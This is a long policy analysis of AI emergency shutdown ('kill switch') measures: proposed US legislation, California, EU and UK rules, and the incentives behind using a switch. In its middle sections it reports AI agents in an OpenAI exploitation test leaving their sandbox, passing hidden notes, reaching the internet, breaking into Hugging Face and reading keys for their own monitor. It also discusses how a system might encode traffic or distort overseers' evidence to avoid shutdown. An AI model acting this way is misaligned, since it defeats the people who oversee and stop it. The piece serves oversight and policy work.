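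The bill covers a company that offers customers an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. These thresholds exclude small firms, and a separate clause exempts academic and non-commercial use. But a new company could release a very capable model and stay outside the law until its sales reached the threshold. The department could close this gap, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

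A covered company would have to be able to stop running the system, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down altogether. It would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, which is slow for an emergency. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets the same limit for most incidents but requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

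All of these are controls over a service. The German broadcaster DW explains that a company would disable or throttle technical processes instead of using a physical switch. The bill would strengthen the second and third steps of Colgan and colleagues' sequence but leave the later ones unchanged, because it requires nothing of chipmakers, landlords or utilities. Federal inspectors could visit a site only to verify a company's statement that it had complied, and would have no authority to cut the electricity if it hadn't.

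The department could issue an order once it determined that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
2. Behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
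4. Loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second requires any harm, so officials could often act early. However, the second and fourth apply only to unintended behaviour. Neither would cover an owner who deliberately used a model to attack a competitor, so prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary criminal law. Insisting on selling a model that officials thought too dangerous wouldn't count as an incident. The bill also wouldn't give the department a clear way to halt the training of a new model, since the company wouldn't yet be offering it to anyone. The bill mainly addresses accidents and would do much less to restrain a developer who intends to continue.

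It might not even cover the accident that Colgan and colleagues describe. The mid-sized firm running the agent probably wouldn't earn $500 million from it. The original developer might well meet the thresholds but has no control over the adapted copy.

### Forty-eight hours to object

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

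The company has 48 hours after receiving the order to file its petition, and the department then has five days to decide. If the department doesn't respond in that time, the petition is considered refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The bill doesn't prevent that court from suspending the order while it considers the case. The company could go there on the first day, without waiting for the department's answer, and almost certainly would. The rule that a petition doesn't suspend the order therefore prevents delay only at the department, and the length of a disputed shutdown would depend on the judges.

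The exception for technical defects could cause more trouble. A company doesn't violate the Act if a "technical defect" causes its noncompliance and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. An off-switch that fails on the day of an emergency has a technical defect, so on a literal reading the company would have a month to repair it. The exception is presumably meant to spare companies from fines over small mistakes, and Congress could easily limit it to periods when no emergency order is in force.

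Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January. If he doesn't get one, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They will be in a better position then, because House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, which makes him part of the leadership that will set the House's agenda from January.

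### The exclusion for testing

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in, and cited the incident as an example of the danger. The break-in can't have prompted the drafting, because the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

The bill might not have applied to that incident, because its definition covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses.) According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation.

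The exclusion arguably stopped applying once the models got out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's test. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. OpenAI's lawyers could say that this phrase must include tests outside a controlled environment, because otherwise it would add nothing. They could also say that there was no loss of control in the bill's sense, because the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set them, though by means it hadn't expected.

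OpenAI would have a further defence, because the test used a model it hadn't released. The bill covers companies that make a system available to others, and OpenAI could argue that it was therefore covered only for the models it was selling.

The department could deal with the unreleased model when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems. But it cannot update the definition of an incident, so only Congress could narrow the exclusion for testing. One fix would be to make the exclusion end as soon as a system affects computers outside the test. This would sensibly still let developers provoke dangerous behaviour in the laboratory without triggering a shutdown order, but a test that broke into somebody else's network would count as an incident.

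### What defying an order would cost

The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, that is about 15% of revenue. It would be a larger share for a company that only just meets the bill's revenue threshold.

| Annual revenue from the system | Revenue per day | Maximum fine as a share of revenue |
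|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 1,460% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 15% |

Revenue overstates what the company would lose by obeying, because a shutdown also cuts some costs. Suppose that half of the $137 million goes on electricity and other expenses that stop when the model does. The company would then lose about $68 million a day by obeying, which is still more than three times the fine. It would probably save less than half, because chip leases continue even when the chips sit idle. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX alone costs about $41 million a day, twice the maximum fine.

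A large developer could therefore treat the fine as a cost of doing business. The department could impose it only after notice and a hearing, and would have to consider any good-faith efforts to comply. Linking the fine to revenue would remove the advantage of size. For example, a maximum of twice the system's daily revenue would be $274 million a day for the largest developer and about $2.7 million for the smallest covered company.

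In addition to fines, the bill would let the department refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for an order against the company. Defying that order would be contempt, and the executives responsible could go to jail. The government would therefore still have to go to court if an owner refused, but it could base its claim on the violation of the Kill Switch Act and would no longer need to rely on a fraud statute to stop a runaway AI.

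### Kennedy's bill and Paul's objection

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require any advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill*, 2026). A single objection blocks such a request, so the outcome doesn't show how many senators support the bill.

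Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His concern is a good reason to define the covered systems narrowly. It applies less to Lieu and Moran's bill, whose thresholds exclude nearly all medical software. But a prescription tool built on a large commercial model would still stop working if the model went offline. The bill requires the department, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

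Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, and Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. Kennedy's bill would help if a developer wanted to stop its own system but had never built the means to do so, though it would do nothing about an unwilling one.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders had a proposal to ban superintelligence and Senator Josh Hawley had an AI safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on either proposal or on Kennedy's bill.

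### California's change of mind

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement two years before any of these bills. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to fully shut down every copy they controlled. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off the machines a customer was using to train or run a model. Lieu and Moran's bill leaves these operators out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone was using them for anything risky.

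Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, is now recommending a stronger measure. His executive order N-9-26 asked a group of experts to explore how companies and the state could make sure that dangerous models can be shut down. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November 2026, with the announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 gave state officials no comparable emergency power. The state could also cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

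None of this is law yet. The legislature would have to pass it, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign.

A Californian power to order shutdowns would be useful because several leading developers have their headquarters in the state, and its courts can easily reach their executives. But many of their data centres are in other states, and California can't send an inspector to a building in Virginia. If a company refused to obey, the state would have to act against the people and bank accounts within its borders.

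Congress might also override a state law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A power to order a shutdown doesn't clearly fall into any of those categories, but the incident reports that would alert California to an emergency do. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a revised outline on 19 November that would let states keep more protective laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, she had not yet released a revised bill.

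### The European Union and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum American fine.

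This power is more like a product recall than an emergency stop. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and the provider might offer commitments to reduce the risk. A company could also comply by blocking European customers while its chips elsewhere kept running. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it may have the same difficulty as the American bill with an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

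A proposed amendment in Britain would have let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, but the government rejected it. The power would have had limited reach, because most of the largest AI clusters are in other countries. If ministers closed a British data centre, an American developer could often serve the same customers from abroad. The power might also discourage companies from building in Britain, which would leave even less hardware there to switch off.

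These are fair arguments against expecting much from the amendment, but they don't apply to a system doing harm from a building in Britain. Only the British authorities can send someone into that building, even if the developer is American and the victims are in other countries.

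## Whether those in charge would use the switch in time

Someone with clear legal authority to use the switch still has to decide when to use it. A shutdown would certainly and immediately cut off customers and leave staff idle while competitors carried on, but the harm it would prevent is uncertain and lies in the future. Mark Nitzberg told Hall that people may have to decide whether to shut a system down before they have all the information.

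### When stopping is worth the cost

Let p be the chance of a disaster if the system keeps running, q the chance that stopping it would prevent the disaster, L the loss if the disaster happens, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × q × L > C.

The left-hand side is the loss that a shutdown would avert on average. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion (L), and a shutdown has an even chance of preventing it (q = 0.5) and costs $2 billion. Then q × L is $50 billion, and $2 billion is 4% of that, so society should stop the system once p is above 4%.

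The developer would bear only part of the loss, because its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth and many victims would never collect anything. Suppose its share is 5%, or $5 billion, while it still pays the whole $2 billion for stopping. Then q × L is $2.5 billion, and stopping pays only if p is above 80%. If p is between 4% and 80%, a developer that cares only about money will keep going when society would want it to stop. A landlord whose share of the loss is close to zero would not switch off a paying tenant on its own initiative, however high p was.

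The rule treats stopping as a one-time decision. In practice an official can wait for better evidence, but q usually falls in the meantime as the system spreads. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.25 overnight, society's threshold would rise from 4% to 8%, so p would have to double to keep the case for stopping as strong as it was the day before. The rule also leaves out partial measures. Pausing one test costs a tiny fraction of $2 billion, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

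A bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure p for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and two honest experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. Money is also a poor measure of L if people would die. The developer's directors might be among the dead, and would then have more to lose than 5% suggests.

Finally, the decision to shut down a system falls to individuals within a company. An engineer who halts an important run for no good reason has to explain the mistake afterwards. Even if the engineer was right, the shutdown may look like a false alarm to everyone else, because the disaster it prevented never happened.

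### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on how people decide whether to use the switch comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages. They also used it to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers.

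*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Most of the other times below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
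| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over Artifactory, and shut it down |
| 7 July | With Artifactory rebuilt, OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives up internal data |
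| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
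| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and ended it without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses AI to sort through security warnings. The company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But the attack ended two days after it was detected, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that several of Hugging Face's security tools had raised warnings, but the company didn't connect them or give them a high enough priority during the attack. The agents' last action came after the security team had cut off network access.

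OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July came six days after Hugging Face had removed the agents, and it was about a separate attack by them on OpenAI's own systems. It came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based, and the responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin shutting down the runs. During that time the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took control of one of the servers hosting their test environment. One agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

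### The decision on 27 June

The on-call staff had a good opportunity to stop the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers. They knew that the agents were passing notes through Artifactory and using it to get into other parts of the network, but they advised letting the run continue.

Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose that pausing the test would have cost OpenAI $1 million in delays and had a 90% chance of preventing a serious break-in, which would have cost the company $100 million. OpenAI should then have paused the test if p, the chance of a break-in without a pause, was above about 1.1%. These figures are made up, but a pause of a few days would have had to be very expensive to change the answer much. It seems more likely that the staff thought p was tiny. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*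 (Forlini, 2026) reports a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that models now have so many capabilities that people can lose track of any one of them.

Different people at OpenAI also knew different things. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in May, and the on-call staff learned of the board in June. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realize the board existed or why it mattered, so they repaired Artifactory and let the tests resume. The agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

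### Whether a physical switch would have helped

Cutting the power to the right chips would have ended the attack, because OpenAI was running the test on its own infrastructure and the outside computers only carried out the agents' commands. The programs the agents had planted at Hugging Face checked for new instructions every five seconds and would have found none. Somebody would still have had to remove the programs and replace the stolen credentials.

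OpenAI could already stop the runs with software, and did so once its staff decided to. A breaker wouldn't have shortened the five and a half hours before that decision, or the three weeks since the first alert. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used a breaker either, because Hugging Face didn't know until 20 July whose agents had attacked it. Even an official with the power to cut off any data centre in the country wouldn't have known which one to choose.

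A physical switch would have been more useful if the software controls had failed. That was a realistic possibility by 19 July, because the agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster and read keys that included some belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. A system resisting shutdown could have used both. It would then have made sense for staff to cut the power at the racks, or to ask the building's operator to do it.

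OpenAI also found it hard to be sure that it had stopped everything. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the whole family of models mainly responsible. Six days later it found another version still running and shut that down too. OpenAI was cooperating and looking for its own model on systems it managed, so an inspector would probably find it harder to locate a model that the owner had hidden.

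### The companies' own emergency stops

OpenAI now uses AI to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Under a new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff knew that the alert was real and judged the activity tolerable. The new rule leaves less room for that judgement, provided that the system rates the alert as serious.

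On 19 July, a decision within half an hour would have stopped the runs before the agents read the keys. But AI agents can do a lot in that time. noze counts 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day of the break-in, and at that rate the agents would take about 160 more actions while staff decided. OpenAI is therefore working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company, and drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

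Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether its monitors catch sabotage than into automatic shutdowns, according to Scribner. Its system can delay a risky action while someone checks it. The research group METR spent three weeks attacking that system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. MuleSoft's product instead blocks the credentials an agent needs to work, so it doesn't depend on the agent obeying a command to stop. That helps only with credentials that the customer's own systems control, and OpenAI's agents found many of theirs on the internet.

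These arrangements are all voluntary, so a company that adopted a 30-minute rule after an embarrassing summer can change it to three hours if it loses a few product launches.

### Replies to the problem of incentives

Michael Vermeer doubts that people would use a kill switch, partly because stopping helps competitors. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June is an example. Tom's Hardware reports that during the 18 days when Fable 5 was offline, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, took the top benchmark positions among available models.

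OpenAI's behaviour after the break-in is some evidence against Vermeer. It paused a type of training called reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI says the work cost it a great deal and delayed its research. But by then the harm had happened, so OpenAI no longer had to guess p, and the whole industry was watching, so refusing to stop would also have hurt the company. Vermeer's worry is about whether a company would stop before the harm happens and others are watching.

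One response is to use automatic triggers, which take the decision away from the person who would bear the consequences. Gruetzemacher compares them to the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge and to automatic shutdowns of nuclear reactors. He recommends them for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, and thinks governments could introduce them now with little political difficulty. For an AI system that is deliberately working against people, he wants officials to authorise a planned series of increasingly drastic measures one at a time, because such a system can adapt to the response.

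The main objection to automatic triggers is false alarms. If shutting down a whole service costs $2 billion, a trigger that goes off wrongly once a month costs $24 billion a year, and its owner will soon disable it. A trigger that pauses a single test can go off every day without much harm. In Nitzberg's version, each chip must receive a signal every minute to keep working, which amounts to a very short operating licence. A computer would send the signal automatically, so somebody would still have to decide to stop it.

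A legal duty to stop gives a developer more reason to do so, as long as the penalty for ignoring it is large and nearly certain. The US bill described in "Who may lawfully order a shutdown" would create such a duty once the government gives an order, but a large developer could afford its fines. BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) describes a response that would start with a slowdown and escalate to a full shutdown. The slowdown would be less disruptive and so easier to order. A duty can also reduce the advantage competitors gain when a developer stops, if they have to stop in the same circumstances. Its weakness is that the developer usually has the best evidence about p and has reason to understate it.

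Liability increases the developer's share of the loss, and insurance can reduce the developer's cost of stopping. The table continues the earlier example, in which society would want a shutdown if the risk were above 4%.

| Arrangement | Developer's share of the loss | Developer's cost of stopping | Developer stops when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $2 billion | 80% |
| Insurance pays half the cost of a precautionary shutdown | 5% | $1 billion | 40% |
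| A certain penalty of $1.5 billion for not stopping | 5% | $2 billion | 20% |
| Liability for a quarter of the loss | 25% | $2 billion | 16% |
| Liability for a quarter of the loss, and insurance for half the cost | 25% | $1 billion | 8% |

Even in the last row, the developer's threshold is twice society's. Liability for a quarter of the loss also assumes that the developer has $25 billion to pay, or an insurer willing to cover it. An insurer covering that much would want to inspect the off-switch and know who was on call at weekends. But insurers set their prices from past losses, and there have been hardly any of this kind.

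The law on who pays for the damage is also unsettled. Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped. The reason is probably that the Act punishes people who gain access intentionally, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to break into anything. A rule that made developers pay for any damage their agents cause, intended or not, would give them a stronger reason to stop early.

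### Ohio in 2003 and Texas in 2021

Grid operators in Ohio in August 2003 and in Texas in February 2021 had to choose whether to cut off customers to save the system, and only those in Texas did so.

According to the 2004 final report of the joint US-Canadian task force on the 2003 blackout, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility serving northern Ohio, failed at 2:14 p.m. on 14 August without its operators realising. Three major power lines failed between 3:05 and 3:41, but the operators saw no alarms and gave too little weight to phone calls from neighbouring utilities. By about 3:46, when people had begun to understand the danger, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout. Nobody did this, and it may already have been too late. Another line failed at 4:05, and within about eight minutes the blackout had spread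 across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It cut off 61,800 MW, about 41 times the minimum cut that might have prevented it, and affected some 50 million people.

In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas shut down power plants while demand for heating soared. According to the official inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered the first power cut, of 1,000 MW, at about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. The grid's frequency, which should be 60 hertz, then fell below 59.4 and stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more power plants would have started disconnecting to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have collapsed. Within an hour of the first order, ERCOT had raised the cuts to 10,500 MW, and the frequency recovered. The cuts later reached 20,000 MW and lasted almost three days.

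The Texan operators' power cuts saved the grid, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, and the inquiry counted at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the outages. Some of the cuts made the shortage worse because they hit gas facilities that supplied the power plants. The facilities' owners hadn't registered them as critical. The cuts were surely still right, because a total collapse could have left the state without power for weeks. ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive about two weeks later, although his critics blamed him for much more than the cuts.

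The Texans could see the grid's frequency on a screen, had limits that engineers had agreed on years before, and could act without asking anyone. FirstEnergy's operators had screens that wrongly showed nothing new. OpenAI's staff in June had an alert but no agreed limit at which they had to stop. AI has no single measurement like grid frequency that everybody trusts to show how close the system is to failure. Developers can at least agree on certain events that always require a stop, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test meant to have no internet access.

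The 2004 task force also recommended that legislators protect operators from lawsuits when they cut off customers under approved guidelines, and that regulators state publicly that such a cut is not a sign of failure. Data-centre operators and utilities would probably want the same protection before switching off an AI developer on an official's order.

### Dependence and deception

A shutdown costs more as people come to rely on AI. In the example, society's threshold is 4% when a shutdown costs $2 billion, 20% at $10 billion and 100% at $50 billion. At that last figure, a shutdown would not be worthwhile even if disaster were certain. The loss from a disaster might also grow as more of the economy runs on AI, but an official will face the cost of the shutdown first.

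In its response, Hugging Face depended on AI to reconstruct what the agents had done, which it says took hours instead of days. Commercial models had refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A general shutdown of AI services would have taken away the investigators' tools as well. Hugging Face advises other companies to keep a capable model ready on their own hardware. A government planning a shutdown would therefore need to decide in advance which machines stay on.

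Gruetzemacher treats extreme dependence on AI as itself a way of losing control, since people could become unable to agree to switch it off. He proposes making shutdowns less harmful through more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. Businesses could similarly keep an older system, or enough trained staff, to operate for a week without AI. However, each business would save money by not doing this as long as the AI service never stops.

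The rule also assumes that nothing has distorted the switch holder's estimate of p, but a capable AI system might be able to distort it. The people deciding rely on logs, summaries and advice, and AI produces a growing share of these. A system would only have to keep them unsure whether it was safe until q had fallen. Even traffic that is merely hard to read can hide a great deal. For example, noze reports that a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials because the agents had encoded the rest.

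Switch holders can reduce this risk by using some evidence the system cannot alter, such as a separate power meter or a network recorder that only people can reach. They can also decide beforehand to treat a silent monitor as a reason to stop, unlike FirstEnergy's operators, who took the lack of alarms to mean all was well.

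## Whether a switch that is never used still works

An emergency shut-off can fail without anyone noticing, because the data centre runs just as well without it. A breaker can seize up, a list of phone numbers can go out of date, or an electrician can run a cable round a lock during a renovation. Engineers call these hidden faults, and people discover them only by testing the device or trying to use it in an emergency.

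### How often an idle device fails

Refineries and chemical plants look for hidden faults with proof tests, which are scheduled trials of safety devices that rarely operate. Suppose that hidden faults occur at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and that technicians test the device every T hours and repair any fault they find. Straight after a test, the device almost certainly works. The chance that it is broken then rises steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average over the whole period is half of that:

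average chance of failure when needed ≈ λT/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides on industrial shutdown systems, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use a rate of two hidden faults per million hours. If a part with that rate is tested every year, or every 8,760 hours, the average chance that it will fail when needed is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.9%. If it is tested every ten years, the chance is about 8.8%.

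A shutdown usually needs several parts to work in turn. For an AI system these might be a monitor that detects the danger, a pager that wakes the staff, a control circuit and a breaker. If any of the four fails, the machines keep running.

| | Test every year | Test every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One part fails when needed | 0.9% | 8.8% |
| A shutdown that needs four such parts fails | 3.5% | 31% |

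The formula slightly overstates the risk when tests are far apart. If technicians test all four parts on the same day every ten years, an exact calculation gives 28% instead of 31%. The fault rate is a bigger uncertainty, because it describes industrial equipment. An AI shutdown would depend more on software and people, which probably fail more often than valves.

The table also assumes that every test finds every fault. A test's coverage is the share of faults it finds, and ignoring it makes safety claims too optimistic, according to *Safety*, an Automation.com guide to these calculations. Suppose a yearly test finds 80% of faults and the rest stay hidden for the device's ten-year life. The average chance of failure is then 0.8 × 0.9% + 0.2 × 8.8%, or about 2.5%, nearly three times the figure for a perfect test. A test that opens a breaker but doesn't check for a second cable would have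 incomplete coverage.

Most proof tests find no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that if such a part is tested once a year, about 56 tests will pass, on average, before the first fault. A manager looking for savings would see a yearly expense that had achieved nothing for decades.

### Why spare equipment isn't enough

An obvious remedy is to install two shut-offs, either of which can do the job. With yearly tests and the same fault rate, both would be broken in only about one in 10,000 emergencies if they fail independently. But if one fault in ten disables both, perhaps because the same technician miswired them in the same way, the chance rises to about one in 1,000, and shared faults account for over 90% of it. In Lundteigen and Rausand's own example, with three sensors of which two must work, shared causes account for about 87% of the chance of failure.

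Spare equipment cannot prevent a budget cut from weakening every part of a shutdown system at once. If a company saves money by testing every ten years instead of every year, all four parts of the system in the table become less reliable, and the shutdown fails 31% of the time instead of 3.5%.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. At 11 p.m. an operator noticed that the pressure in the tank was higher than normal but within its working range, according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. By a quarter past midnight the pressure was rising rapidly. A relief valve opened and released gas that drifted over nearby housing and killed thousands of people.

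The plant had several systems to prevent this or limit the harm. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes how the gas passed through a series of idle safeguards. The other details in the table come from Union Carbide's own investigators, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* and quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03* by the Bhopal Medical Appeal, a campaign group.

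| Safeguard | What it should have done | Its condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Kept the liquid near 0°C to slow any reaction | Off for five months, with the tank at 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warned the operators | Not working |
| Gas scrubber | Neutralised escaping gas | On standby since 23 October |
| Flare tower | Burned whatever got past the scrubber | Out of service for maintenance |

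The four systems' outages weren't independent. If they had been, and each system had been out of action one night in ten, all four would have been out together one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The plant was losing money and had cut its maintenance staff. It had also stopped making the chemical in October, so operators put the scrubber on standby, although 83 tonnes of the chemical were still on site.

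The flare tower shows why a repair can be as dangerous as a fault. Lundteigen and Rausand consider two shut-offs that each develop one hidden fault per million hours. If the operator keeps the plant running and disconnects both shut-offs for a month whenever one needs repair, the chance of having no protection when it is needed rises from about 1 in 39,000 to about 1 in 670. Stopping the plant during the repair would add no risk, but the operator would lose a month's production.

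The evidence about Bhopal calls for some caution because vested interests hampered the investigations, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. Union Carbide, for example, had an interest in blaming sabotage or its Indian subsidiary. That makes its list of disabled safeguards fairly believable, since the list was embarrassing no matter who let the water in. Even well-maintained safeguards might only have reduced the number of deaths rather than prevented the disaster, because the scrubber was too small for a release of that size.

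### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 people. The well's blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, had blades that could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Either of its two control units could trigger the blades automatically if they lost contact with the rig.

The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2014 that both control units were faulty. Bad wiring had drained a battery in one. The other had a miswired valve, and it probably worked only because a flat battery in that unit happened to cancel out the wiring fault. The blades then closed on a pipe that had buckled out of position, so they failed to seal the well. Routine tests had not revealed the bad wiring because they didn't run the automatic system the way it would run in an emergency.

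The rig's general alarm worked, but it couldn't sound automatically. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified that managers had set it to "inhibited", so that sensors lit up a control panel but did not set off the alarm. He said they didn't want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed normal maritime practice, because it let the crew on the bridge judge the danger first. Both accounts may be true. Frequent false alarms are a real problem, and companies that monitor AI agents around the clock will have them too.

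### Triton

A proof test also can't protect against later sabotage. In 2017 intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These are small computers that do nothing except shut the plant down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The intruders installed malware, now known as Triton, which the US Justice Department says was designed to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, the department charged an employee of a Russian research institute over the attack.

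The attack failed because the intruders made mistakes. Twice that year, the controllers detected internal errors and shut down the plant. According to later press accounts, engineers blamed the first shutdown on an equipment fault and restarted the plant. OpenAI's staff responded similarly in July 2026, when they repaired Artifactory and let the tests resume.

Each controller at the plant had a physical key switch that would probably have blocked the malware if it had been set to "run". Staff had left the keys in the "program" position, presumably because that made routine changes easier.

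The formula λT/2 assumes that faults are random, but an attacker chooses when they happen. If intruders can disable a safeguard an hour before they act, its record in yearly tests is little evidence that it will work. The AI agents that read the keys to OpenAI's monitoring tool could have tried something similar. This is another reason to keep the breakers off the network, although a bribed employee could still sabotage one.

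### The disputed launch codes

The best-known story about a neglected safeguard may not be true. In the 1960s the US government fitted coded locks to its Minuteman nuclear missiles so that crews couldn't launch them without a code from higher command. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later a nuclear weapons researcher, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept every lock set to eight zeros until 1977. He said that commanders feared the locks would delay a launch in wartime, and that the crews' checklist included making sure the locks were still set to zeros.

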